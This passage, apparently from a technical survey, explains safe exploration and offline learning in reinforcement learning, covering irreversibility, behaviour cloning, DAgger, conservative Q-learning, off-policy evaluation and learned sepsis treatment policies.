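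The result depends heavily on the phrase "every environment". A designer who knows that touching a live wire a sixth time won't bring paradise can build an agent that rules it out, and the proof no longer applies. In an online discussion, *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*, one commenter made this point, saying that people know the laws of physics won't change tomorrow. One of the paper's authors replied that people are only "pretty sure" of this, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. I think both are right, but about different things. The theorem is an argument against a standard of optimality, while the dilemma it illustrates is milder for agents that know more. The theorem also sets no timescale, so an agent could finish its useful life before the disaster came.

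Another commenter, Wei Dai, asked why the conclusion wasn't simply to use a Bayesian agent, which assigns a probability to each possible environment and maximises its expected reward. Such an agent can stop exploring when the odds are poor. In an example from the paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 until some unknown date, which may never come, and 1 from then on. Trying the second action at the start is worth 0.5875 on average, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. After a failure at step 100, one more try is worth less than 0.46, so the agent stops trying. The author replied that everything then depends on the agent's starting probabilities, since almost any behaviour is optimal for some starting beliefs. A Bayesian agent can therefore still be confidently wrong about what is dangerous.

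Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a supervisor. The more it expects to learn from watching the supervisor act, the more likely it is to hand over control. They prove that it eventually does at least as well as the supervisor, and that the probability of handing over goes to zero. They tested it on a ten-by-ten grid in which each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap. An agent that fell into a trap lost 30 points per step forever. The supervisor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee did better than both its supervisor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It handed over control on about 7% of steps. Its exploration is safe, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee could still destroy itself when it acts on its own and generalises badly from what it has seen.

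The author in the discussion concluded, "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." A summary in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, was less pessimistic. Its writer often tries new foods without knowing how good they will taste, but is quite confident that they aren't poisonous. An agent with a good model of the world could likewise explore where it is unsure of the reward but sure that no permanent harm will follow. This seems the better conclusion, and it is close to what Moldovan and Abbeel's rover does. Exploring this way requires a model that is reliable about permanent harm in particular.

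### Learning from experience what can't be undone

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, tried to learn such a model from recordings, without anyone labelling which actions were reversible. They trained a program to predict which of two moments from the same recording came first. If a glass is whole in one picture and broken in the other, the picture with the whole glass came first. If the arm is on the left in one and on the right in the other, either order is equally likely. When the order is easy to predict, an irreversible change probably happened between the two moments.

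The program scores an action by estimating how often the state before the action appears *later* than the state after it. In the long run, the score is 1/2 for an action that the agent always undoes and 0 for one that it never undoes. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that the score is at least half the probability that the agent returns to the earlier state under the policy that produced the recordings. A score near zero is therefore good evidence that the agent seldom returned under that policy.

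However, a policy may not return to an earlier state even when it could. If the arm always works from left to right, the program may wrongly classify moving right as irreversible. To prevent this, the recorded policy must sometimes try every action. If each action has at least probability ρ in every state, an action that can be undone in K steps scores at least ρᴷ/2. For the glass-stacking arm with ε = 0.1, ρ is 0.01, so an action that can be undone in three steps is guaranteed a score of only one in two million, which is too small to distinguish from zero in practice.

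The method did much better in experiments than this suggests. In Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a careless push can leave a box stuck for good, its estimates closely matched the truth, even though some pushes take at least 17 moves to undo. An agent that lost points for irreversible moves learned to solve all 1,000 levels in the test set. In another test, Grinsztajn and colleagues had an agent balance a pole on a cart by choosing actions at random, but blocked those the method rated too hard to reverse. The agent kept the pole up almost indefinitely, while two standard learning algorithms managed at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps.

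In a third test, an agent had to reach a goal without stepping on grass, which its footsteps spoil permanently. With blocking, it learned the task without spoiling any grass. But the program that did the blocking had already learned from 100,000 recordings of an agent that walked at random and spoiled plenty of grass. The program can't flag damage that its recordings never show, so, as with other recorded data, some agent has to make the mistakes first.

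The choice of threshold also matters greatly. On a simulated cliff, where a fall ends the run, an agent that moved at random and blocked actions scoring below 0.1 always survived the full 250 steps in still air. When each move carried a 10% chance of a gust towards the cliff, the agent survived only 56 steps on average with the same threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.4 brought the average back up to 248, but in the grass test, thresholds above 0.4 blocked every route to the goal. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises relying on a single threshold, and comparing only moments close together in time, which can hide a long route back. It instead counts how often the agent returns within K steps.

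Grinsztajn and colleagues note that an irreversible change can be good, because it can remove a risk permanently. Even a perfect estimate of reversibility would therefore not measure harm, and someone would still have to decide which permanent changes matter.

### Sorting a task's possible errors

Before letting an agent learn by acting, its designer can list the errors it might make and ask the same questions about each:

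- What would have to be restored? The agent, its equipment, the people nearby and their property may each need a different remedy.
- Has anyone actually carried out the repair, starting from the state the error would leave behind? A backup that nobody has ever restored is weak evidence that deleted files can be recovered.
- How long does the way back stay open, and would anyone notice the error in time? Some poisons have an antidote that works only in the first few hours.
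- What does one recovery cost, and how many will the agent need while it learns?
- Do repeated small errors add up to one that can't be undone, as when minor knocks slowly crack a joint?
- How sure are the answers, and do they come from evidence or from a guess?

An error is recoverable if its repair has been shown to work and can be repeated as often as learning requires. It is costly if the repair works but the owner has the resources for only a few repairs. It is irreversible if no repair exists, or if the chance to make one will pass before anyone notices the problem. If nobody knows which kind an error is, it is safer to treat it as irreversible until someone finds out without causing it.

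| Error | What recovery takes | Class |
|---|---|---|
| The arm drops a tumbler | A new tumbler and 20 seconds of a technician's time | Recoverable |
| The arm drives its gripper into the table | A new gripper and a week without practice | Costly |
| The arm hits a technician in the eye | Nothing can restore the lost sight | Irreversible |
| The dosing program sets one day's dose slightly low | A higher dose the next day | Recoverable, if the patient is stable |
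| The dosing program causes a reaction that needs hospital care | A week in hospital, followed by full recovery | Costly |
| The dosing program damages a patient's kidneys before any test shows it | Nothing can reverse the damage | Irreversible |

A mistake's class depends on the surroundings as well as the action, so a designer can sometimes move a mistake into a milder class. Cohen and colleagues compare this to how parents try to arrange a world where their children can explore almost safely: "Breaking an arm is fine; breaking a neck is not." For the glass-stacking arm, the designer could use plastic tumblers, a weaker motor, and a cage that cuts the power when a technician opens the door.

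## Learning from demonstrations and records without acting

Plastic tumblers reduce the damage from the arm's mistakes, but the arm still has to make mistakes to learn. If an operator has already guided it through fifty clean stacks, it can first learn from those recordings without breaking anything. Behaviour cloning copies what the operator did. Offline reinforcement learning also uses the recorded rewards to work out which actions were worth copying.

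### Copying a demonstrator

Behaviour cloning treats each recorded step as an example with a known answer. The input is the state, and the answer is the action that the operator took. The learner looks for the policy that gives the fewest wrong answers. For n recordings of T steps each, the simplest measure of error, or *loss*, is

loss(π) = (recorded steps at which π picks a different action) / (n × T)

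The loss doesn't include a reward, so cloning also works for tasks where nobody knows how to write one.

But the loss counts errors only in states the operator visited. Suppose the operator always lowers the glass over the centre of the stack, and the copy lowers it a centimetre too far to the left. No recording shows what to do from there, so the next action is partly a guess. A bad guess moves the arm even further from the recorded states.

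Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard worst-case analysis. Let ε be the copy's error rate in the operator's states, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the chance that the copy ever leaves the operator's path is at most Tε. Once it has left, the worst it can do is pay the full cost at every step, which comes to at most T. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

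Tε × T = T²ε

With an error rate of 0.001 and a task of 100 steps, the copy has up to a 10% chance of straying and can lose up to 100 when it does, so the bound is 10. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the bound.

Some tasks behave this way. In an example Ross and colleagues cite, a program predicts a sequence and uses each output to predict the next. One wrong output makes the following ones wrong, until a second error cancels the first. At the same error rate of 0.001, their formula gives an average of 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps and 17.7 in 200.

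More demonstrations may not help. Ross and colleagues tested cloning in a racing game where a badly steered kart falls off the track. A program learned to steer from the screen image by copying a person's driving. Extra laps of data didn't reduce the number of falls, because the person's laps were all much alike and showed little about how to recover from a mistake.

### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

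The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It collects the missing answers as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner clones the recordings.
2. The learner's policy performs the task, and the expert says what the right action would have been in every state it reached.
3. The learner adds these answers to its data, trains again on everything, and goes back to step 2.

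The error rate ε now refers to states that the learner itself visits. Over T steps it makes Tε mistakes on average. If u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost when the expert takes over straight afterwards, the extra cost is at most

uTε

With u = 1 and the same numbers as before, this bound is 0.1, a hundredth of the bound for cloning. Ross and colleagues prove that DAgger finds a policy that meets this bound, apart from an added constant, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. However, the error rate may differ between the two methods, because DAgger's learner has to give correct answers in a wider range of states.

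In the racing game, 15 rounds of training, each one lap long, were enough for DAgger to produce a policy that never fell off the track. DAgger also did better than cloning at *Super Mario Bros.*, where the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so its recordings never showed how to get free. With DAgger, the learner got stuck during training, and the expert provided the action it would take there, which the learner then learned.

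DAgger therefore requires the learner to act during training, and its earliest policies are usually its worst. The expert can share control in the early rounds, which reduces the number of mistakes but doesn't eliminate them.

The improved bound also depends on mistakes being recoverable. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the task, u may be as large as T, which makes uTε no better than T²ε. DAgger's guarantee is therefore weakest for the errors that the previous section called irreversible.

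### When a longer task is no harder to copy

For more than a decade, the T² result was a standard argument for interactive methods like DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that cloning can do much better than this under certain conditions. They use the *logarithmic loss*, which adds up

log(1/π(a|s))

over all recorded steps. A policy that gave the operator's action a probability of 0.99 adds 0.01 for that step, while one that gave it a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Language models learn to predict text by minimising the same loss.

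Adding these logarithms along a recording amounts to scoring the probability of the operator's whole sequence of actions. This lets Foster and colleagues bound the chance that the copy departs from the expert anywhere in an attempt, instead of bounding the error at each step and multiplying by the length. If an attempt can earn at most R in total, a departure costs at most R. With probability at least 1 − δ, the copy's expected shortfall is then at most

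8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

where |Π| is the number of policies that the learner can choose from. The length of the task doesn't appear. With a million policies, 1,000 recordings, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.14, whether the task takes 100 steps or 10,000.

Length drops out completely only under several conditions:

- The expert's policy must be among those that the learner can express.
- The learner must use the same parameters at every step, as neural networks normally do. With a separate rule for each step, the number of possible policies grows with the task, and so does the bound.
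- The total reward must have a fixed limit, as it does when only success earns a reward. If each step can earn up to 1, the shortfall can grow in proportion to T.
- The expert must always choose the same action in the same state for the bound above to hold. An expert who varies makes copying harder, and with rewards at every step, the number of recordings needed can grow with T² again.

Foster and colleagues tested the theory by training neural networks to copy other neural networks. When the task was controlling a simulated walking figure or playing an Atari game, the copies fell no further behind the originals as the task got longer. The gap did grow when the task was closing open brackets in the right order, because longer strings needed a more complex policy.

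The first condition is the hardest to meet when the expert is a person. In these experiments the copy had the same network design as the expert, so it could express the expert's policy. The kart's controller, by contrast, was a simple weighted sum of the pixels in a 25-by-19 image, and a human driver almost certainly steers by something more complicated. *Super Mario Bros.* had a similar mismatch, since the expert there was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. When no available policy matches the expert, some error remains however many recordings there are, and it can still build up with length, so the old failures are compatible with the new guarantee.

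### Small errors in continuous actions

The glass-stacking arm chooses among ten actions, so it can match the operator's choice exactly. Many real robots choose a continuous quantity, such as a joint speed, and their copy of the operator's choice will nearly always be slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that this error can grow exponentially with the length of the task. For example, an error that grows by 10% a step is nearly 14,000 times as large after 100 steps.

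The result holds even for a machine that settles after a disturbance if nobody touches the controls. The proof uses two such machines that the demonstrations don't distinguish well enough. Each has an expert whose corrections keep it steady but would make the other machine unstable, so whatever the learner copies will destabilise one of them. In a simulation of such a machine, sending no commands led to larger errors than any of the learned policies at first, but smaller errors in the end.

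The problem comes from the limited information in the demonstrations, so offline reinforcement learning can't solve it either if it has only the expert's data. The proof assumes a fairly simple kind of policy, one that responds smoothly to the current state and whose randomness doesn't depend on that state. If the machine is unstable when left alone, however, every kind of policy has the problem. These results describe worst cases. The walking figure that Foster and colleagues used also had continuous actions, and imitation got no harder as the task got longer.

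Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, analyse two practical remedies. The first is *action chunking*, in which the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out without observing the state in between. This stops the policy from reacting to its own small errors and making them larger. It works if the machine is stable on its own, as a robot arm is when its motor controllers hold whatever position they are given.

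For less stable machines, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding random noise to the expert's actions during some demonstrations. The expert has to correct the disturbances this causes, so the recordings show how to recover. On a simulated running robot, adding enough noise worked about as well as methods that consult the expert repeatedly. Neither remedy requires the learner to act during training.

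But adding noise is a mild form of exploration, even with a competent operator in control throughout. Small random movements are easy to justify when a robot arm is stacking plastic tumblers, but a doctor would need a much better reason to vary patients' doses at random.

### Estimating the value of actions nobody took

To improve on the operator, offline reinforcement learning usually estimates Q(s,a), the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. If the estimates are right, the best policy is to choose the action with the highest Q in each state.

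The usual way to learn Q is the *Bellman update*. For each recorded step from state s to state s′, the learner moves its estimate towards

r + γ × max Q(s′,a′)

where r is the recorded reward and the maximum is over all actions a′. The record supplies everything except the values of Q in s′, for which the learner must rely on its current estimates. The arm has ten possible actions there, and the operator may have tried only one. For the other nine, the learner has to guess.

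Taking the maximum favors estimates that are too high. Suppose ten untried actions all have a true value of 5, and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The largest of the ten errors averages about 1.5, so the learner values the state at about 6.5 on average. With 100 actions, the expected overestimate would be about 2.5.

The next update passes this overestimate back to the previous step, where the learner takes another maximum. If each step added the same overestimate and γ were 0.99, the values would end up about 150 too high.

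An agent that can act corrects such errors when it tries an action it overrates and gets a worse result than it predicted. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a learner with only fixed records never gets this correction. They compared methods on records from simulated robots, using a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is an expert. On recordings of an expert making a two-legged "half-cheetah" run, cloning scored 107, while a standard algorithm designed for live practice scored −1.9.

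### Two ways to distrust untried actions

One remedy is to keep the learned policy close to the behaviour policy, the one that produced the data. The learner first estimates how often the operator took each action in each state. It then limits how far its own action probabilities can differ from those estimates, and uses only actions from this limited policy in the Bellman update. If the operator never let go of a glass in mid-air, the limited policy rarely selects that action, so an error in the action's estimated value has little effect on the update.

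The weakness of this approach is its first step, estimating the behaviour policy. A log may mix the work of several operators and an old control program, and Kumar and colleagues note that such a policy can be hard to estimate. Staying close to it may also mean repeating poor decisions recorded in the log.

Their own method, conservative Q-learning, lowers the estimated values instead. In its main version, the learner chooses Q to minimise

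α × average of [log Σ exp Q(s,a′) − Q(s,a)] + ½ × average of [Q(s,a) − target]²

where the averages are over the recorded steps, the sum is over all possible actions a′, and the target is the value from the Bellman update. The second part is ordinary learning. The first part lowers the values of all actions, especially the highest, and raises the value of the recorded one. The number α sets how strongly it does this.

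Suppose the recorded action has a value of 2, and two untried actions have estimates of 2 and 3.5. The logarithm pushes each value down in proportion to exp Q, so the action at 3.5 gets 69% of the downward push and the others get 15% each. The recorded action also gets a full unit of upward push, so its value rises overall. The second part of the formula ties the recorded action's value to the data. Nothing in the data supports the estimate of 3.5, so it keeps falling until it no longer stands out.

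Kumar and colleagues prove that, if α is large enough and the policy changes slowly, the estimated value of the policy is no higher than its true value. With more data, α can be smaller. The method did especially well on mixed records. On mixed random and expert half-cheetah data, it scored 92.5, compared with 1.3 for cloning and 30.2 for the best method that stayed close to the behaviour policy. On expert data alone, it scored slightly less than cloning.

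Too much pessimism makes a learner reject good actions as well as bad ones. In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Oh (2026) reduce this pessimism by updating from several consecutive recorded steps instead of one, which keeps the estimates closer to how the behaviour policy actually performed. They prove that the resulting policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy. In a standard set of tests, their method consistently beat methods that update one step at a time.

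### What pessimism guarantees

For any method of this kind, a short argument bounds how much worse the chosen policy can be than any other. Suppose the learner's estimate of each policy's value is the true value minus a penalty that is never negative and is large if the policy relies on actions with few records. The learner picks the policy with the highest estimate. Its true value is at least that estimate, which is at least the estimate of any other policy. The chosen policy therefore falls short of any other by no more than the other policy's penalty.

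For example, suppose one way of stacking glasses has a true value of 8 and appears often in the records, so its penalty is only 1. Another has a true value of 10, but nobody has tried most of it, so its penalty is 6. The learner estimates their values as 7 and 4 and picks the first. It misses the better policy, but it can't do much worse than the best policy that the data cover well.

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, put numbers on this. In the method they analyse, the penalty for an action shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of times it appears in the data. An action with four records thus gets about ten times the penalty of one with 400. If the total reward is at most 1, the shortfall compared with the best possible policy is at most about

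√(C × S × H / N) + C × S × H / N

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here S is the number of states, N is the number of recorded steps, and H = 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead the learner looks. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes an action in some state and how often the data show it. If the best policy spends 10% of its time on something that makes up 1% of the data, C is at least 10. If the data leave it out altogether, C is infinite and this bound guarantees nothing.

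Poor coverage is common because people who run real machines have good reasons not to experiment with them. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues warn that existing logs may have far less data and coverage than learning algorithms are designed for.

Pessimism protects against lower rewards than expected, so it prevents harm only if the rewards reflect that harm. It also does little for a policy that has already reached a state with no records, where every action is equally unfamiliar. An engineer who wants to choose α without letting the policy act also needs a way to test the choice from the records alone.

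### Joining the good parts of different recordings

A small grid shows how offline reinforcement learning can combine the strengths of different demonstrators. Suppose a robot moves around a grid of nine squares, with rows ABC, DEF and GHI. Entering D earns 2 points and entering I earns 1. There are two recordings:

- The first goes A, D, E, H, G and earns 2 points.
- The second goes C, B, E, F, I and earns 1 point.

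The robot must now start from A. If it copies both recordings, it goes down from A and right from D, as in the first recording. At E it has one example of going down and one of going right, so it reaches I half the time and averages 2.5 points. If it copies only the higher-scoring recording, it always earns 2.

A learner that uses Bellman updates works backwards from the rewards. With γ = 0.9, and with pessimism ruling out the moves that nobody tried, it gets these values:

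| Square and move | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| F, down to I | 1 | 1 |
| E, right to F | 0.9 × 1 | 0.9 |
| E, down to H | No later reward | 0 |
| D, right to E | 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.81 |
| A, down to D | 2 + 0.9 × 0.81 | 2.729 |

At E, the learner prefers to go right. Its route is A, D, E, F, I, which earns 3 points and appears in neither recording.

This works only if E is the same situation in both recordings. If the robot in the second recording had picked up a key at B and needed it to get into F, the learner would send the robot from A to a locked door. So the state has to include whether the robot has the key. With a real robot arm, two recordings almost never pass through exactly the same state, so the learner must also judge correctly which states are similar enough to join.

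In 2020, Kumar and colleagues tested conservative Q-learning and cloning on mazes in which a simulated four-legged robot had to combine parts of different recordings to reach its goal. Conservative Q-learning scored 61 and 54 on two medium-sized mazes and 16 and 15 on two large ones. Cloning scored 0 on all four. Combining recordings clearly helped, but the low scores on the large mazes show that it gets harder over long routes.

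### Which method does better

If the data cover exactly what an expert does, rewards add little. In 2022, Kumar and colleagues proved that without further assumptions about the task, no offline method can do much better than cloning on such data. The only remaining problem is what to do in states the expert never visited, and the records contain no data about those states.

Rewards help more when a task has only a few critical moments. The arm can carry a glass across the table along many paths, and only the grip and the release need much care. Cloning trains the arm to reproduce every detail of the operator's path, including the arbitrary ones. A learner with rewards can learn that most of the paths are equally good.

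Rewards also help when the data contain mistakes. Kumar and colleagues compared cloning with conservative Q-learning on three simulated robot-arm tasks. The "noisy" data included failed attempts by a less reliable version of the expert. The amount of data was the same in both cases. The table gives success rates.

| Task | Cloning, expert data | Conservative Q-learning, expert data, untuned | The same, tuned | Conservative Q-learning, noisy data |
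|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, then grasp | 33% | 23% | 52% | 92% |
| Close, open, then grasp | 17% | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Pick, place, open, then grasp | 15% | 12% | 24% | 86% |

The noisy data were far more useful than the expert data because they showed what happens after a mistake. So for the glass-stacking arm, the most valuable recordings may be those in which the operator dropped the glass or nearly did.

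The results also depended on tuning. Across 11 sets of expert data, which also included mazes and a robot hand, untuned conservative Q-learning beat cloning on only one. After tuning that used no new practice, it beat cloning on eight, though some of the differences were small. Cloning is therefore probably the better starting point for someone who has clean demonstrations and little experience with these methods.

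### Language-model agents

Researchers have begun to apply offline learning to software agents built on language models. Such an agent runs inside a *harness*, the program that organises its work and decides, for instance, when to call a tool or submit an answer. In *HARNESSMDP*, Yi and Song (2026) left the language model unchanged and trained a controller on logs of earlier runs. At each step, the controller chooses one of seven operations: observe, retrieve, call a tool, draft, check, revise or submit.

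The controller learns by a weighted form of cloning, without estimating Q. If a run scored G, and runs of the same task scored Ḡ on average, every step of that run gets the weight

exp((G − Ḡ)/β)

where a smaller β gives good runs a greater advantage. With β = 0.3, a run that scored 0.3 above the average counts about seven times as much as one that scored 0.3 below it. Comparing runs of the same task prevents the controller from favouring whatever it happened to do on easy tasks.

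The table shows how much each method changed the agent's average score, in percentage points, compared with the original harness.

| Type of task | Weighted cloning | Plain cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | +18.2 | +8.2 |
| Databases | +13.2 | +5.8 |
| Coding | +10.0 | −8.3 |
| Planning | +2.6 | 0.0 |
| Knowledge work | +1.4 | −0.4 |
| Research questions | −0.3 | −4.2 |
| Long memory | −0.3 | −5.8 |
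| Using several tools | −1.3 | −6.8 |

Weighting by results beat plain cloning on every type of task, which is good evidence that the scores in the logs contain useful information. The case for replacing the original harness is weaker, because the gains over it were large on three types of task but small or negative on the other five. Each type also had only 20 test tasks, and the same scoring rules supplied the training rewards and judged the test results.

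The clearest change was that the agent checked its work more often. On the first six types of task that Yi and Song built, the original harness checked before submitting in 1 of 1,080 runs, and the trained one did so in 113. Forcing a check every time made little difference to the scores and lowered them by 2.3 points in planning, so the benefit seems to come from choosing when to check. But on research questions, the trained agent submitted too early in an extra 25% of runs.

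Yi and Song acknowledge that the controller can't directly learn strategies missing from its logs. To get more variety, they included runs from harnesses designed to explore. Giving a whole run one weight also means that a wasted step in a successful run counts as much as the step that made it succeed. On the nine-square grid, this method would favour going down at E only because the recording with that move had already earned 2 points at D.

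## Deciding whether records can stand in for acting

Before a hospital uses a dosing policy that was learned from records and never tried on patients, someone must decide whether the records are good enough to make trial and error unnecessary. Much of the research on this question concerns sepsis, a severe reaction to infection in which the organs start to fail. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that tighten blood vessels to raise blood pressure, but they disagree about the best doses.

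### What the records must contain

For every action the new policy would take, the records must show someone taking it in a similar state. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) trained a standard algorithm on the records of sepsis patients and found that it tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest of them. Most of these patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died anyway, so the algorithm rated the untried alternative higher. An engineer can look for this failure by counting how often the people in the records took each recommended action in each state, since a recommendation with a low count is mostly a guess.

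Some of the recorded decisions must also be good. A learner can combine the good parts of different records, but it can't find a treatment that nobody gave. Gottesman and colleagues think a realistic aim is to help clinicians imitate "the best doctors at their best moments". Records can't stand in for acting if even their best results fall short of what the owner needs, or if everyone did much the same thing. In medicine it can be hard to tell which decisions were good. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), 228 critical care physicians chose treatments for difficult sepsis cases. Without AI advice, they picked a treatment that an expert panel rated optimal 47.1% of the time, and their choices included an average of 7.7 different treatments per case.

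The records must also include the reasons for the decisions. Suppose that doctors give a high dose mostly to severely ill patients:

| Patients | Deaths on the high dose | Deaths on the low dose |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 160 of 400 (40%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Mildly ill | 5 of 100 (5%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| All | 165 of 500 (33%) | 90 of 500 (18%) |

The high dose saves lives in both groups, yet overall it looks almost twice as deadly. If the files include severity, a learner can compare patients of similar severity and get the right answer. If they don't, severity is a *hidden confounder*, an unrecorded factor that affects both the decision and the outcome. Similarly, if the glass-stacking arm's operator slows down on hearing a glass crack, and the log has no sound, slow movements will appear to break glasses.

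No calculation can prove that the records contain every confounder, so someone who knows the work has to judge this. Warning signs include a treatment that is known to work but looks harmful, or an estimate that changes sharply when someone adds a variable. The *E-value* measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain a result. *ABC'S of AI* applies it to OVISS, a 2025 study of more than 14,000 patients with septic shock. The study estimated that following a learned policy for when to start the drug vasopressin would reduce the odds of death by 19%. The E-value was 1.46, so a hidden factor associated with both the treatment and death by a ratio of 1.46 each could account for the whole benefit. A confounder of that size is quite plausible, since doctors see much at the bedside that never enters the records.

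A recorded reason can also get lost when a program summarises the patient's state. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' measurements into 100 groups and learned a policy that gave everyone in a group the same treatment. When they repeated the sorting from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices.

Records can stand in for acting only if the world has not changed since they were made. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) lists this among the field's standard assumptions, along with the absence of hidden confounders. An engineer can test the first assumption by training on earlier years and testing on later ones, or by training at one hospital and testing at another. In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) warns that the common practice of splitting records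 at random hides such changes. Zhao adds that a new policy itself changes the world, because its actions lead to states that the old policy seldom reached.

Finally, there must be a way to check the policy before anyone uses it. *Off-policy evaluation* does this by estimating from records how the policy would perform. It's worth testing any such method first on obviously bad policies, such as choosing doses at random. If its estimates don't distinguish these from competent treatment, its estimate for a new policy is of little use.

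### Weighting the records that agree

The basic method of off-policy evaluation is *importance weighting*. It gives more weight to records in which the behaviour policy happened to do what the new policy would do. With N records, the estimated value of the new policy π is

V(π) = (1/N) × Σ wₙRₙ

where Rₙ is the total reward in record n. Its weight wₙ is a product over all the steps in the record:

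wₙ = Π π(aₜ|sₜ) / b(aₜ|sₜ)

Here b(aₜ|sₜ) is the probability that the behaviour policy would take the recorded action.

Suppose doctors choose at random which 20% of patients get a drug. Of those who get it, 70% survive, compared with 60% of the others. A new policy would give the drug to 80% of patients. Each treated patient then gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each untreated patient a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. For 100 patients, the estimated number of survivors is

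(20 × 4 × 0.7) + (80 × 0.25 × 0.6) = 68

This is correct, since 80% of patients would have a 70% chance of survival and the rest a 60% chance.

The estimate becomes unreliable on long tasks. Suppose the new policy always picks the same action in a given state, and the doctors picked that action half the time. A record has a weight above zero only if the doctors' actions matched the policy's at every step. Over 20 steps, the chance of this is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. With 20,000 records, there is only a 2% chance that even one matches, and if one does, its weight is about a million. The estimate is therefore almost always zero and occasionally enormous. It would be right on average over many sets of records, but that doesn't help a hospital that has only one set.

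A common repair is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of by N. This keeps the estimate within the range of real outcomes, but introduces a bias. If only one record matches, the estimate is simply what happened to that patient. To see how serious the problem is, an engineer can calculate the *effective sample size*,

(Σ wₙ)² / Σ wₙ²

If nine records have a weight of 1 and a tenth has a weight of 91, the ten records are worth only 1.2.

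Of the 3,855 patients in Gottesman and colleagues' test data, doctors had treated an average of only 25 exactly as the learned policy recommended. Those patients stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) capped each record's weight at 10¹⁰, which still allows one patient to count as much as ten billion patients with a weight of 1.

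The method works better when the new policy stays close to the old one. It also works better when rewards arrive at every step, as with blood sugar in diabetes, because each reward then needs a weight only for the steps that led up to it. Knowing b, the old policy's action probabilities, exactly also helps. A robot can log these probabilities as it acts, but an engineer has to estimate a doctor's from the same imperfect records.

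### Filling the gaps with a model

*Model-based* evaluation uses the records to build a model of what follows from each action, then uses that model to estimate how the new policy would do. It can use every record, so its results vary much less. But it assumes the model is accurate in every situation the new policy reaches, including those with few records.

Gottesman and colleagues show how far off such a model can be. They assigned 100 points for survival and −100 for death, with later results counting for less. The actual death rate of 21% corresponded to a score of about 30. If no patient had died, the score would have been about 51. Their model estimated a score of about 70 for the learned policy, which would require every patient to survive and stays to be roughly half as long.

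*Doubly robust* evaluation starts with the model's prediction and uses weighted records to correct it. For a single decision, the estimate is the average over all records of

Q(s,π) + [π(a|s)/b(a|s)] × (r − Q(s,a))

where Q(s,a) is the reward that the model predicts for the recorded action, r is the actual reward, and Q(s,π) is the prediction for the new policy's choice. Suppose the model in the earlier example wrongly predicts that 90% of treated patients survive. On its own, it would put survival under the new policy at 84%. The treated patients make up a fifth of the records, have a weight of 4 and did worse than predicted by 20 percentage points. The correction is therefore 0.2 × 4 × (−0.2) = −0.16, which brings the estimate back to 68%.

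With enough data, a doubly robust method gives the right answer if either the model or the behaviour probabilities are right. If both are wrong, the answer isn't guaranteed to be right, and the weights still multiply on long tasks. Gottesman and colleagues' learned policy seemed to do better than the doctors when they used a doubly robust method, but not when they used a purely weighted one. All these methods also assume coverage and no hidden confounders, so Zhao advises against treating agreement between them as proof.

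### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to learn sepsis treatment from records is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They trained it on 80% of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital and tested the final version on 79,073 admissions at 128 other American hospitals.

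The program worked as follows:

1. It divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps, with 48 variables such as blood pressure, laboratory results and age.
2. It sorted these steps into 750 states. For each drug it allowed five dose levels, including none, which gave 25 possible actions.
3. It counted how often each action led from one state to another, leaving out transitions that occurred fewer than five times.
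4. It calculated the policy with the highest expected reward, where survival earned 100 points and death cost 100.

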